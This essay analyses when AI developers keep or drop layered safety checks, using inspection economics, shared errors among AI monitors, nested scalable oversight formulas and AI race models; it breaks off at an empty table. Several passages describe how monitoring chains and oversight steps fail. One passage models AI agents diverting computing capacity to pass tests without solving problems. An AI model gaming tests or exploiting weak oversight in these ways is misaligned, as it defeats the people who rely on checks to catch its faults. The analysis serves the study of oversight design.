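Factory managers have faced similar decisions for much longer. The statistician W. Edwards Deming gave them a rule, which SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains. A company that buys parts, some of them defective, can either pay to inspect each part on arrival or pay more to repair the finished product if the part turns out to be bad. Under Deming's rule, the company should inspect every part if the defective share is higher than the inspection cost divided by the repair cost, and none if it is lower.

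In one of Deming's examples, a company paid 30 cents to test each integrated circuit for its televisions. A bad circuit cost $30 to fix later, so testing would pay only if more than 1 in 100 were bad. Only 15 in 100,000 were bad, but the company tested every circuit. Each television held 60 circuits, so the company wasted nearly $18 per television. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for 25 cents, and a mistake cost $500 to correct. One transaction in 1,000 had a mistake, twice the break-even rate, so the store should have checked every transaction.

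Inspecting half the parts is never the best choice under this rule, because it costs half as much as inspecting them all and saves half as much. Random audits can still make sense because they change what people do. A borrower who might be audited has a reason to be honest, but a circuit is no less likely to be faulty because somebody might test it. Likewise, the possibility of a check gives a developer a reason to be honest about its AI model, but it doesn't make an accidental flaw in the model less likely.

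Partial inspection can also be best when inspecting one item gives information about the others. This is often true of AI transcripts, since one case of cheating suggests that the same model has cheated elsewhere. A sample may therefore be enough to decide whether to look further.

Under Deming's rule, the middle layer in the three-layer example is worth its $150,000 cost to society if more than 0.4 percent of models have a defect. For a developer that bears a tenth of the loss, the break-even rate is 4.2 percent. The actual rate is 2 percent, so it is best for society to have every model inspected and for the developer to inspect none.

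Two of Deming's conditions are hard to meet in AI. He assumed that a final test would catch any product with a bad part, so a defect missed earlier would have to be repaired but would never reach a customer. No final test for frontier AI is that reliable. He also assumed a stable process with a known defect rate, and SPC for Excel warns that even a company with a policy of no inspection must inspect enough to know that the rate hasn't changed. Each frontier model comes from a new training run, so the last model's record is weak evidence about the next one. A developer that drops a layer also loses some of the evidence it would need to see that it should restore the layer.

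A factory must also choose where on the production line to inspect. *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort* (Lindsay and Bishop, 1964) showed that the total cost of inspection and scrap is lowest at an extreme, which *A Computer-Based Model for Inspection Planning* (Trippi, 1968) explains as inspecting either every item or none at each possible point. A line with ten possible inspection points therefore has only 1,024 plans to compare. Trippi's method calculates the cost of going from each inspection point to the next, and a computer finds the cheapest route down the line.

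In his model, inspectors never miss a defect. An inspector at the end of the line would catch them all, so an earlier inspection adds no safety and only saves work on items that the factory will have to repair or scrap. Suppose a later stage costs $40 per item and an inspection before it costs $1. If 5 percent of items arrive beyond repair, the inspection saves an average of $2 of wasted work per item and pays for itself, but at 2 percent it saves only 80 cents, less than it costs.

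A fault in the training data is cheaper to fix before a long training run than after it, so an AI developer will pay for that check even if it cares nothing about harm to others. By the time a finished model reaches outside assessors, the developer has already spent most of the money, and a check at that point mainly protects other people. I therefore expect developers to be more likely to cut late intermediate layers than early ones with the same catch rate.

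Trippi found that putting inspection points in slightly the wrong places had fairly little effect on total cost. Inspectors' mistakes complicate matters more. *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process* accounts for these mistakes and finds that the best policy at each stage usually divides conditions into two ranges, one for inspecting and one for not inspecting, but that this pattern does not always hold.

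### People who rely on each other

The three-layer example assumed that each layer is equally effective whether or not the others exist, but people often work less hard when there are other layers. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more guards could make those facilities less secure.

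Sagan gave three reasons why adding safeguards can backfire, and Ghaffarzadegan sets them out and tests them in a simulation in *How a System Backfires*. First, an added component can bring down the whole system. A third engine helps an aircraft if the other two fail, but it could also catch fire, and an extra guard could be working for the terrorists. Second, guards may do less because they expect others to do the job, which Sagan calls social shirking. Third, people who feel well protected may take more risks.

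In the simulation, infiltration by insiders could make extra guards backfire. Shirking wasted effort and made the infiltration problem worse. Overconfidence did not cause a backfire, but it left the system more vulnerable to one. These results mostly show what follows from the simulation's assumptions.

*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004), a reply to Sagan, shows that the size of the shirking effect matters a great deal. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards together are 84 percent effective, three are 83 percent, five are 56 percent, and six are useless. Bunn instead assumed that each additional guard reduces every guard's effectiveness to 85 percent of its previous level. Combined effectiveness then rises to about 92 percent with five guards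 and declines slowly after that. If the figure is 95 percent instead of 85, combined effectiveness rises to nearly 100 percent and stays there for any plausible number of guards.

Nobody had published data to settle which version was right. Bunn also pointed out that extra guards could make each guard more effective. Some guards at American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might persuade them to stay. With more guards, a plant can also require two people to be present for any critical task, which hinders a lone traitor. Bunn suggested using mock attacks to measure the effect of adding guards. A developer could do something similar by planting known faults in its records and counting how many each layer finds, with and without the others in place.

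*Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) models when adding people to a team helps it catch errors. Each member chooses how carefully to look for an error. Taking care requires effort, and everyone receives the same punishment if the whole team misses the error. As the team grows, each member becomes less careful because the others will probably find it. Whether the larger team does better depends on how quickly the effort required rises with the level of care.

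Suppose halving the share of errors a person misses always takes the same extra effort. If one person working alone would miss 4 percent of errors, two people will each put in half the effort and miss 20 percent. Together they will miss 20 percent of 20 percent, or 4 percent, so paying a second person doesn't reduce the errors missed. A second person helps if each halving takes more effort than the last, and makes things worse if each takes less.

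Some evidence comes from hospitals, many of which require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it to a patient. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of them. Nurses did some form of double-check for more than 93 percent of these doses, but only 1 percent got an independent check. In nearly all the other checks, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second.

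When policy required a double-check, doses that got a complete one did not have a significantly lower error rate than doses that got an incomplete one or none. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. But when nurses chose to do a double-check that policy didn't require, the odds of an error were 29 percent lower. Perhaps nurses paid more attention to checks they had chosen, but the study was observational, so the doses they chose to check may have differed in other ways.

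The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to settle whether independent checking works. It does show how a layer can remain on paper after it has stopped doing much. The wider evidence is also limited. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox and Li (2019) found 13 studies, three of them high quality. Only one of those three linked double-checking to fewer errors. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American safety organisation, accepted that good studies were lacking, but argued in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously* that hospitals should still use independent checks selectively.

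Nurses make an informal version of the developer's calculation. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that nurses short of time deliberately skip the second check when the risk seems low or when they trust their own and their colleagues' accuracy. Junior nurses may also hesitate to question a senior colleague's work. A developer's internal reviewers could easily be as hesitant to question their own managers. The paper recommends requiring independent checks mainly for higher-risk situations, and giving nurses the time, staff and space to do them.

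### AI checkers that share errors

AI monitors can make the same mistakes as each other, even though one doesn't check less carefully because another is running. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them, so another firm's model may not give a developer an independent second opinion.

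The value formula can account for shared errors if C is the catch rate on defects that the other layers miss, which may be much lower than the rate on all defects. If the middle layer still catches 60 percent of all defects but only 10 percent of those the other two miss, its value falls from $720,000 to $120,000. At a price of $150,000, it is now a waste of money for society as well as for the developer.

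A layer can also be more valuable when the other layers share errors. If the first and third layers share many errors, they might jointly miss 15 percent of defects, instead of the 6 percent they would miss if their errors were independent. A middle layer that still caught 60 percent of what they missed would be worth $1.8 million. Even a developer that bore only a tenth of the loss would value it at $180,000 and pay for it. So a checker with a mediocre score that makes different errors may be worth more than a better one that resembles the checkers already in place.

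A developer can act on this only if it knows which errors its layers share. Test results usually give a catch rate for each checker, but two checkers with the same rate could catch exactly the same errors or almost entirely different ones. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence for this reason. Kim and colleagues' results support the concern, though agreement between wrong answers on test questions doesn't directly measure how often two monitors would miss the same dangerous act.

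Layers can avoid shared errors by relying on different kinds of evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers through which countries could check one another's large AI projects. One uses security features inside AI chips, and two use outside devices that record either the data passing between chips or measurements such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Many of the technologies don't exist yet, and the layers that depend on people could fail together if a government kept its staff loyal or frightened.

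If each of the six layers independently caught half of all violations, together they would miss about 1.6 percent, and five would miss about 3.1 percent. A government under pressure to save money might easily accept that difference. Each layer also has several jobs, such as confirming that a country uses its AI chips as declared and that it has no hidden data centres. A layer that does the first job perfectly but omits the second leaves a large gap, because doing one job doesn't make up for skipping another.

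### Layers that make the next one possible

Some proposals for controlling very capable AI are designed around a chain of models. Suppose people trust a weak model and want to know whether they can trust a much stronger one. The weak model may be unable to oversee the strong one directly, but it might be able to oversee a model slightly more capable than itself. If that model proves trustworthy, it can oversee the next, and so on up to the strongest. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls this nested scalable oversight.

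They treat each step as a contest between an overseer and the model it oversees, and they rate both sides with Elo scores, the system used in chess. A player with a 400-point advantage wins ten times for every loss. Each model has one score for general ability and one for each side of the contest. The general gap is the difference in general ability between the first overseer and the final model. The domain gap is the difference between the first overseer's score as overseer and the final model's score as the overseen side.

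Assume that one extra point of general ability adds one point of skill on either side, so both slopes are 1. If the chain has n equal steps, the overseen model's advantage at each step is

x = domain gap − general gap + (general gap ÷ n)

and the chance that every step succeeds is

[1 ÷ (1 + 10^(x ÷ 400))]^n

More steps make each contest easier for the overseer, because the two models are closer in ability. But all the steps have to succeed, so each extra step is also another chance to fail. With a general gap of 1,000 points and a domain gap of 200, the formula gives these results:

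| Steps | Overseen model's advantage | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +200 | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| 2 | −300 | 84.9% | 72.1% |
| 3 | −467 | 93.6% | 82.1% |
| 4 | −550 | 96.0% | 84.8% |
| 5 | −600 | 96.9% | 85.6% |
| 6 | −633 | 97.5% | 85.7% |
| 10 | −700 | 98.3% | 83.8% |

Six steps are best, but cutting to three loses less than 4 percentage points. Cutting from three to two loses another 10 points, and cutting from two to one loses 48. A developer that knew these figures would stop before the large losses. If a failure would cost $1 billion, the developer bears a tenth of that, and each step costs $1 million, it would keep four steps, although five would be best for society. But a developer that judges by experience might see no effect from the first three cuts and reasonably but wrongly expect the next two to be harmless.

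The overall chance of success also depends on which steps the developer cuts. The table assumes that the developer spaces the remaining steps evenly. If it instead removes two neighbouring models from the six-step chain without respacing the rest, one overseer must oversee a model 500 points stronger than itself, and the overall chance of success falls to 78.6 percent. Removing two models that aren't neighbours leaves it at 83.2 percent.

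Backup layers also become more valuable as others disappear. The two structures differ more when somebody does a check badly. If the middle layer in the earlier example catches only 30 percent of defects, half its usual rate, the share that gets past all three layers rises from 2.4 to 4.2 percent. If one step in the six-step chain has only a 50 percent chance of success, the chance for the whole chain falls from 85.7 to 44 percent. Dropping that step openly and spacing out the other five would have kept it at 85.6 percent. A token check in a chain can therefore be far worse than no check, because every later step relies on a model that nobody has properly verified.

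The example favors overseers, since it implies that an overseer as capable as the model it oversees would win 99 percent of the time. If the general gap is no larger than the domain gap, an equally capable overseer has no advantage, and Engels and colleagues find that a single step is best. With both gaps at 400, for instance, one step succeeds 9.1 percent of the time and two steps succeed 5.8 percent of the time. They prove that a single step is best when the gaps are equal and when the domain gap is very large, and their numerical results support it in between. Extra layers in such a contest only add places to fail, so a developer would do better to make the contest more favorable to the overseer than to add steps.

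Estimates based on experiments were much lower than 85.7 percent. Engels and colleagues had language models play four games that stand in for oversight, including a debate in front of a judge and a search for hidden flaws in computer code. From the results, they estimated that with a general gap of 400 points, the best possible chain would succeed 51.7 percent of the time in the debate game, where a judge who guessed would be right half the time. In the other three games, the estimates were between 9.4 and 13.5 percent.

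The models date from early 2025 or before, so these percentages don't describe current systems. The experiments also tested only single steps, and the formula assumes the steps are independent. In practice, a model that wrongly passed one step might do a poor job of overseeing the next, or a later step might expose an earlier mistake. The formula isn't yet reliable enough to set the number of layers for a real system, although the shape of the losses would probably hold even if the inputs were fairly inaccurate.

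A developer would also have to run the chain more than once. If it does so for every new model, with an 85.7 percent chance of success each time, the chance that every run succeeds falls below half by the fifth model, or by the third with two steps. Engels and colleagues make a similar calculation for a case where one failure means a permanent loss of control, and argue that how often developers take the risk matters as well as how large it is.

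Ordinary safety checks contain chains too. In OpenAI's monitoring, detectors pass cases to automated investigators, which alert the staff who can pause the work. If each stage handles 90 percent of serious cases correctly, the chain stops about 73 percent of them. Removing the detectors to save money would leave the investigators with nothing to investigate, unless they read every transcript themselves, which would cost far more.

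## How competition makes skipping pay

The three-layer example left out the cost of delay, which can easily exceed the price of the check. Suppose the middle layer, which costs $150,000, also delays the release by a week, and a week is worth $1 million to the developer. Of that, $800,000 is business the developer would take from rivals by releasing earlier, and $200,000 is new business that nobody would otherwise have had.

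For society, the $800,000 only moves from one company to another. The check therefore costs society $350,000 ($150,000 for the work and $200,000 for the wait) and prevents an average loss of $720,000, so it is worth having. But the developer counts the full $1 million as a loss, which brings its cost for the check to $1.15 million, so it will drop the check even if it bears the whole loss from a defective model.

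The full skip condition is

price of the layer + delay cost > developer's share of the loss × value of the layer

where the value is the average loss that the layer prevents when the other layers are in place. If the left side is larger, dropping the layer raises the developer's expected profit. Without the delay, a developer kept this layer if it bore more than about 21 percent of the loss. With the delay, it would have to bear 160 percent, so making companies pay for all the harm they cause would not be enough.

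If every rival has to wait too, nobody gets a head start, and the week's delay costs each developer only the $200,000 of new business. A fully liable developer now keeps the check, which is worth $720,000 to it and costs $350,000 in total. A developer that bears a tenth of the loss values the check at $72,000 and still drops it. To break even on the check, a developer now has to bear about 49 percent of the loss.

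Suppose there are only two developers, both fully liable, and the $800,000 goes to whichever releases first. Compared with a world in which both skip the check, one developer's gain or loss is:

| | Rival checks | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Developer checks | +$370,000 | −$430,000 |
| Developer skips | +$800,000 | $0 |

Each developer is better off skipping whatever its rival does, so both skip, although each would be $370,000 better off if both checked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a binding agreement to check would solve it. But if each developer bears only a tenth of the loss from a defect, each would be $278,000 worse off if both checked, so they would agree to skip. An agreement among developers helps the public only if the developers themselves have enough to lose from a defect.

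The cost of delay also changes which kind of check a developer wants. At these prices, society would accept a wait of nearly three weeks for the middle layer, while a fully liable developer racing against others would accept about four days. That developer would pay up to $577,000 for an equally good check that took one day, nearly four times the price of the week-long one. Competition therefore favours automated checks over human ones, even when the human ones are cheaper.

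Some checks are too slow to be worth it. If a week were worth $50 million and a fifth of that were new business, the wait alone would cost society $10 million, far more than the $720,000 of losses the check prevents. The check would pay for itself only if a defective model did about $14 billion of damage instead of $1 billion. A frontier model could do that much damage, but nobody can measure the amount in advance, and a developer in a hurry has a reason to assume a low figure.

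A week's delay may also matter more to the people in charge than the lost sales suggest. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that we should treat AI company leaders as basically rational people who think that winning the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most of what people can, means deciding the fate of humanity. A leader who believes that, and trusts themselves more than their rivals, will be very reluctant to lose a week.

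### From one shortcut to a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman put this reasoning into a formal model in 2016, and most later models build on it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains the model. Each firm's capability determines how quickly it could develop a transformative AI system if it took no precautions, and precautions slow it down. The fastest firm wins, and the winner's precautions determine the chance of a disaster that would destroy everything of value. A firm can improve its chance of winning by cutting its precautions a little, which gives its competitors a reason to cut theirs.

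In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that each divide a limited budget between speed and safety. If the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and with a higher chance of disaster.

They also identify a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect to lose by achieving AGI. For example, suppose a race carries a 20 percent chance of a disaster that would cost each firm $10 billion, and taking part is otherwise worth $1 billion to each firm on average. Each firm then expects to lose $1 billion. But a firm that drops out gives up its $1 billion and still faces most of the $2 billion average loss, because its rivals carry on without it.

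In this model, giving every firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but it can make a disaster more or less likely, depending on which side of the same cutoff the market is on. Mergers, limits on resources and binding commitments can each make people better off in some circumstances. The results show only the direction of these effects, so a regulator can't use them to work out how many firms would be too many.

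### How much faster developers go when they race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, builds a quantitative model of the race among three AI developers during a "takeoff period". This period starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

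A catastrophe at any of the three developers wipes out the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one of them wins a commercial prize, and a developer improves its odds by arriving early. A developer a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with a third if all three are level.

Slowing down gives safety research more time before models reach each new level of capability. Gan calculates how much an extra month has to reduce the total danger before a developer will accept it:

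hurdle for a racing developer = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

hurdle under a common rule = r

N is the number of developers, and r is the monthly discount rate, which measures their impatience. π is the prize's share of everything at stake, and κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning it. The first term is N × r because each developer counts only its own share of the danger it adds, in this case a third. The second term is the value of taking the prize from somebody else. Under a common rule, all the developers move together, so neither effect arises.

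With Gan's figures, the common-rule hurdle is 0.25 percent a month and the racing hurdle is 8.3 percent. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of the racing hurdle, ignoring the rest of the danger adds 0.5, and the contest adds 7.5. A racing developer will therefore accept a month of delay only if it does 33 times as much good as the common rule requires.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
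|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three developers, no reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three developers under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

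The 69 months would maximise the developers' joint payoff. Gan leaves out harm to everyone else, so the common rule is what three selfish companies would want if they could bind one another. He also leaves out the income the companies would earn from customers along the way, which could change the best speed.

If one developer alone slows to the level a common rule would set, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is about 27 percent of the reduction a common rule would achieve. The developer that slowed gives up most of its chance of winning the prize. A voluntary pledge by all three would not hold, because at that pace each could gain by speeding up again.

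More safety work reduces risk less when developers race than when they follow a common rule. If all three racing developers raise their safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent. Under a common rule, the same increase would bring it down to 4 percent. The difference arises partly because racing developers respond to safer models by going faster. Their research share rises from 50 to 75 percent, which uses all the computing power left after safety work. When models are safer, taking an extra month removes less danger, so the delay is harder to justify. In a separate calculation, Gan makes safety research more productive and finds that faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the safety gained.

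Gan uses this result to assess the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on four layers of controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord sets no limit on speed, so each company would still gain as much by speeding up. In the model, audits can make the race less dangerous by increasing safety work or making it more productive, but they can't slow it down. Making the four layers compulsory wouldn't change this.

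Real audits take time, unlike the ones in this calculation. A check that delayed every developer for the same month would give safety research an extra month without giving any developer a lead, but developers would still have the same reason to rush the rest of their work. A check that delays only the public release might not slow their research at all.

In Gan's model, the advantage of a head start would also disappear if every developer published its capability findings at once. Nobody could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real publication falls well short of this. Companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they do publish.

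All these numbers depend heavily on calibration, which means choosing a model's inputs so that its results match certain targets. The 18 months and the 75 percent are judgements, not measurements, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers put half their computing power into capability research, then set the strength of the contest to match. So the finding that the contest accounts for most of the hurdle follows largely from that assumption.

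If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is lower, at 25 percent, a common rule reduces it to 3.8 percent, and the racing hurdle is about 7 times the common-rule hurdle instead of 33. The contest then explains less than half of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, averaged over the two orders in which Gan removes the causes. If the chance is below about 12 percent, even the strongest contest does not make developers choose the assumed 50 percent share. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent, although the risk of a full-speed takeoff should be higher than those general estimates.

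Slowing down also makes sense only if safety researchers learn something useful in the extra time. If they learned nothing, an extra month would only prolong the exposure to dangerous models, and in Gan's calibration even the common rule would not slow anyone. The gap between 18 and 69 months depends on these particular figures, but the general result that competitors go faster than they would jointly choose does not.

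### When rivals can hold back together

In Gan's model, developers choose a research share once and stick to it. Real companies watch each other and react, which gives them a way to punish a rival that speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety knowledge advances steadily in the background. A disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits is possible only if the more advanced firm exceeds the level that safety knowledge can handle.

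They call it racing when both firms always go at full speed, and pacing when the firms keep level with safety knowledge. In the simplest version, the danger is a constant λ whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety. The outcome then depends on two cutoffs:

lower cutoff = (1 − g) × (α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − g) × α

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of a firm's top speed, α is how fast a firm's profits rise with its own progress, and β is how fast they fall with its rival's progress. If λ is below the lower cutoff, the firms race and can't sustain pacing. If λ is above the upper cutoff, only pacing is stable. Between the cutoffs, either can happen.

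With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so the firms race at a danger of 0.3. If safety research speeds up and g rises to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and a danger of 0.3 rules out constant racing. Fudenberg and Koh show more generally that faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient firms all favour pacing.

Trust matters in the middle range. In one example, both firms would earn 16 percent more by pacing than by racing. But if a firm with a small lead slows down and its rival never does, the firm earns 1.5 percent less than if it had kept racing. Each firm would be right to do what it expects the other to do, whether that is pacing or racing.

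The middle range is (1 − g) × β wide, so it grows with the damage that each firm's progress does to the other. This gives a more hopeful reading of the $800,000 in the opening example. When most of the value of a head start is taken from rivals, checking alone is expensive, but firms gain little if they all race, so they have more reason to accept a common wait.

The firms can hold each other to a slower pace only if each can see what the other is doing. Companies often use new models internally for months before releasing them. When Fudenberg and Koh add such a lag, a firm can build a lead in secret, and its rival responds too late to take the lead away. In the middle range, pacing works only if the lag is short enough. With α, β and g at 2, 1 and 0.5, and a discount rate of 3, the longest lag that works is about seven times as long when the danger is 0.9 as when it is 0.6. Firms need to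 detect each other's moves fastest when the danger is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile.

An outside assessor working inside the company could shorten the lag, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest METR as an example. Even an assessor who never finds a defect may help a developer by showing rivals that the developer isn't secretly racing, provided that the rivals receive the information and believe it. The earlier value formula left out this benefit.

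These results are proofs about a simplified industry and aren't calibrated to real data. That makes them more general than Gan's numbers, but nobody can use them to tell whether today's industry is in the racing range or the middle one. They also assume only two firms, which agree on how dangerous their models are and how far safety knowledge has come. If the firms disagreed on either point, one could more easily convince itself that going faster is safe.

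### When competition favours checking

A defective model can send customers to rivals, just as a late one can. That loss belongs in the skip condition because it adds to the developer's private loss, even though society doesn't lose the business. In the example, the middle layer prevents a bad release in 0.072 percent of cases, so a developer facing a $1.15 million cost for the layer will keep it if a bad release would cost more than about $1.6 billion. A fully liable developer already loses $1 billion. If a serious failure would also drive away $600 million of business, that added loss would offset the competitive pressure to skip the layer.

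For a developer that bears only a tenth of the damage, the lost business would have to come to $1.5 billion. A large company might well lose that much after a scandal, but a start-up worth $500 million can't. Reputation also works only if people learn about the failure, trace it to the right company, and don't blame the whole industry. If one company's accident drives customers away from all AI companies, the careful ones lose business too.

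Customers can also pay for checks directly. A bank or hospital may refuse to buy a model that no outsider has tested. If passing the middle layer brought in an extra $430,000 of business, a fully liable developer would keep that layer despite the delay. A developer bearing a tenth of the loss would need nearly $1.1 million. But customers pay mainly to protect themselves, so they have more reason to ask whether a model leaks their data or makes mistakes in their contracts than whether it might attack a stranger's servers. They also have to be able to tell a thorough check from a token one.

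*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that fierce competition should lead developers to invest considerably in safety for many types of accident. They could even invest too much, depending on how the returns to safety research compare with the returns to other research. Developers have a competitive reason to do safety work that also makes their products more reliable. Competition is less likely to help with rare disasters, which most developers will never experience.

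Prices may also restrain the AI agents themselves. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms that give computing capacity to AI agents, which can use it for useful work or divert it, for example to passing a test without solving the problem. The agents pursue both the firm's profits and their own test scores. If agents everywhere divert more capacity, there is less useful AI work for people to build on, so firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to divert less.

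However, diversion in this model also raises the chance of a loss that hits the whole economy. The loss would reduce profits but not the agents' test scores, so a higher chance of it makes useful work less attractive to them. If this effect is strong enough, the economy can settle at either a low or a high level of diversion.

Pinter then lets firms pay for verification, for example by adding hidden tests that make false success harder. Pinter finds that firms don't always buy too little, even though other firms share the benefit. A single firm that verifies more gets more useful work from its agents at the going wage. When all firms verify more, they all want more workers and wages go up, so each firm gains less than it expected. A small coordinated cut in verification would make people better off if there were no risk of a common loss. When that risk exists, more verification also protects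 everyone else, so the overall effect can go either way. Moving a little money from AI capacity to verification does help, because it reduces diversion without reducing useful output.

Pinter's result usefully corrects the idea that firms always check too little, but it covers a different kind of check. Pinter's firms pay for the computing power their agents use and verify to stop the agents wasting it, so the firms get most of the benefit. They aren't racing to release a model, and checking doesn't delay anything. The result applies much more to a company that wants its coding agents to write working code than to a developer deciding whether to wait for outside assessors.

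For rough estimates, Pinter asked four AI models for plausible inputs. From their twelve main answers, he calculated that agents would divert 1 to 7 percent of capacity, with a 0.1 to 1.3 percent chance of a common loss. In some of the more pessimistic scenarios, that chance rose to 68 or 83 percent. Because the inputs are AI models' guesses, the results show what the theory would imply in each case and are not evidence that markets are keeping real agents in check.

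### Races between people, and between AI models

Data on how people behave in such a race are scarce. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people recruited online and asked each to play a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more straight away. After the fifth round, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

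A winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the group's maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. The maximum was 10 percent for the first group, 60 percent for the second and 90 percent for the third. In all, 340 people completed the experiment.

From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 55.8 percent when it was 60 percent, and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent. The researchers had planned in advance to compare the 60 and 90 percent groups, and they found no real difference. A separate test of participants' risk attitudes didn't predict their choices either. The 10 percent group chose Unsafe somewhat more often, but the researchers added that group later, and the difference is no longer statistically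 significant once they account for participants' backgrounds and risk attitudes.

The prize may explain why the higher risk had so little effect. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. If one of them plays Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize. Even with a maximum risk of 90 percent, a single Unsafe round carries only a 10 percent chance of a setback, so the player earns about 99 points on average. But if both always play Unsafe, they earn about 7 points each. Small shortcuts are very profitable as long as the rival doesn't take them too, much as in the $800,000 example.

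The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's last move. In one analysis, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had done so. The link was weaker and only borderline significant in the type of analysis the researchers had planned, which accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is also mixed. Players who were behind took more risks mainly when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, and this result was significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis.

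Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition. The setback also hurt only the player who caused it. With an AI system, much of the harm would fall on other people, which makes the shortcut more tempting than in the game. However, companies have boards, lawyers and far more than £2 at stake, which could make them more cautious than the players.

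A month later, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had AI models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time, while the seven models compared with them ranged from 17 percent (GPT-5-nano) to 83 percent (Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite). Each model played in a fairly narrow style, and the human players varied much more. In races of three to five players, adding competitors had no consistent effect on how often the models chose Unsafe.

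It is hard to know whether the models were weighing speed against safety. Pham and colleagues tested how well another model, the small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the race. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time, and the expected payoff only 17 percent. In a separate test, replacing the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q changed how the model played, and some of the changes depended on which letter stood for which move.

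## Who pays the verifier, and what that does to the findings

A developer under competitive pressure can influence what a verifier reports instead of dropping that layer of verification, which may be cheaper and attracts less attention. How easily the developer can do this depends on who pays the verifier and, even more, on who can take the work away.

### The invoice and the final cost

The company that receives the invoice for a check often recovers part of the money from somebody else. Suppose a law makes every developer monitor its models as they run, which raises the cost of serving each customer. Developers raise their prices, some customers leave, and the two sides end up sharing the cost. In a competitive market,

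customers' share = supply response ÷ (supply response + demand response)

The supply and demand responses are the percentages by which the quantities sold and bought change when the price changes by 1 percent. If the supply response is 3 and the demand response is 1, customers pay 75 percent of the cost. If customers can easily switch to a free model that nobody monitors, the demand response might be 9, and their share would fall to 25 percent.

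A flat fee for each new model, such as the $150,000 check in the earlier examples, is the same whether the model has a thousand customers or a million. It therefore doesn't change the most profitable price, and the developer's owners bear it at first. Customers may pay later if such fees keep small developers out of the market and leave the large ones freer to raise prices. A developer that buys a check its rivals skip also can't pass on much of the cost unless customers value the check.

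Who ultimately bears the cost of verification matters for fairness, but it has little effect on what the verifier finds. Even if customers bear three-quarters of a monitoring bill through higher prices, the power to dismiss the monitor stays with the developer that hired it.

| Who pays | Who usually chooses the verifier | What the verifier fears losing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
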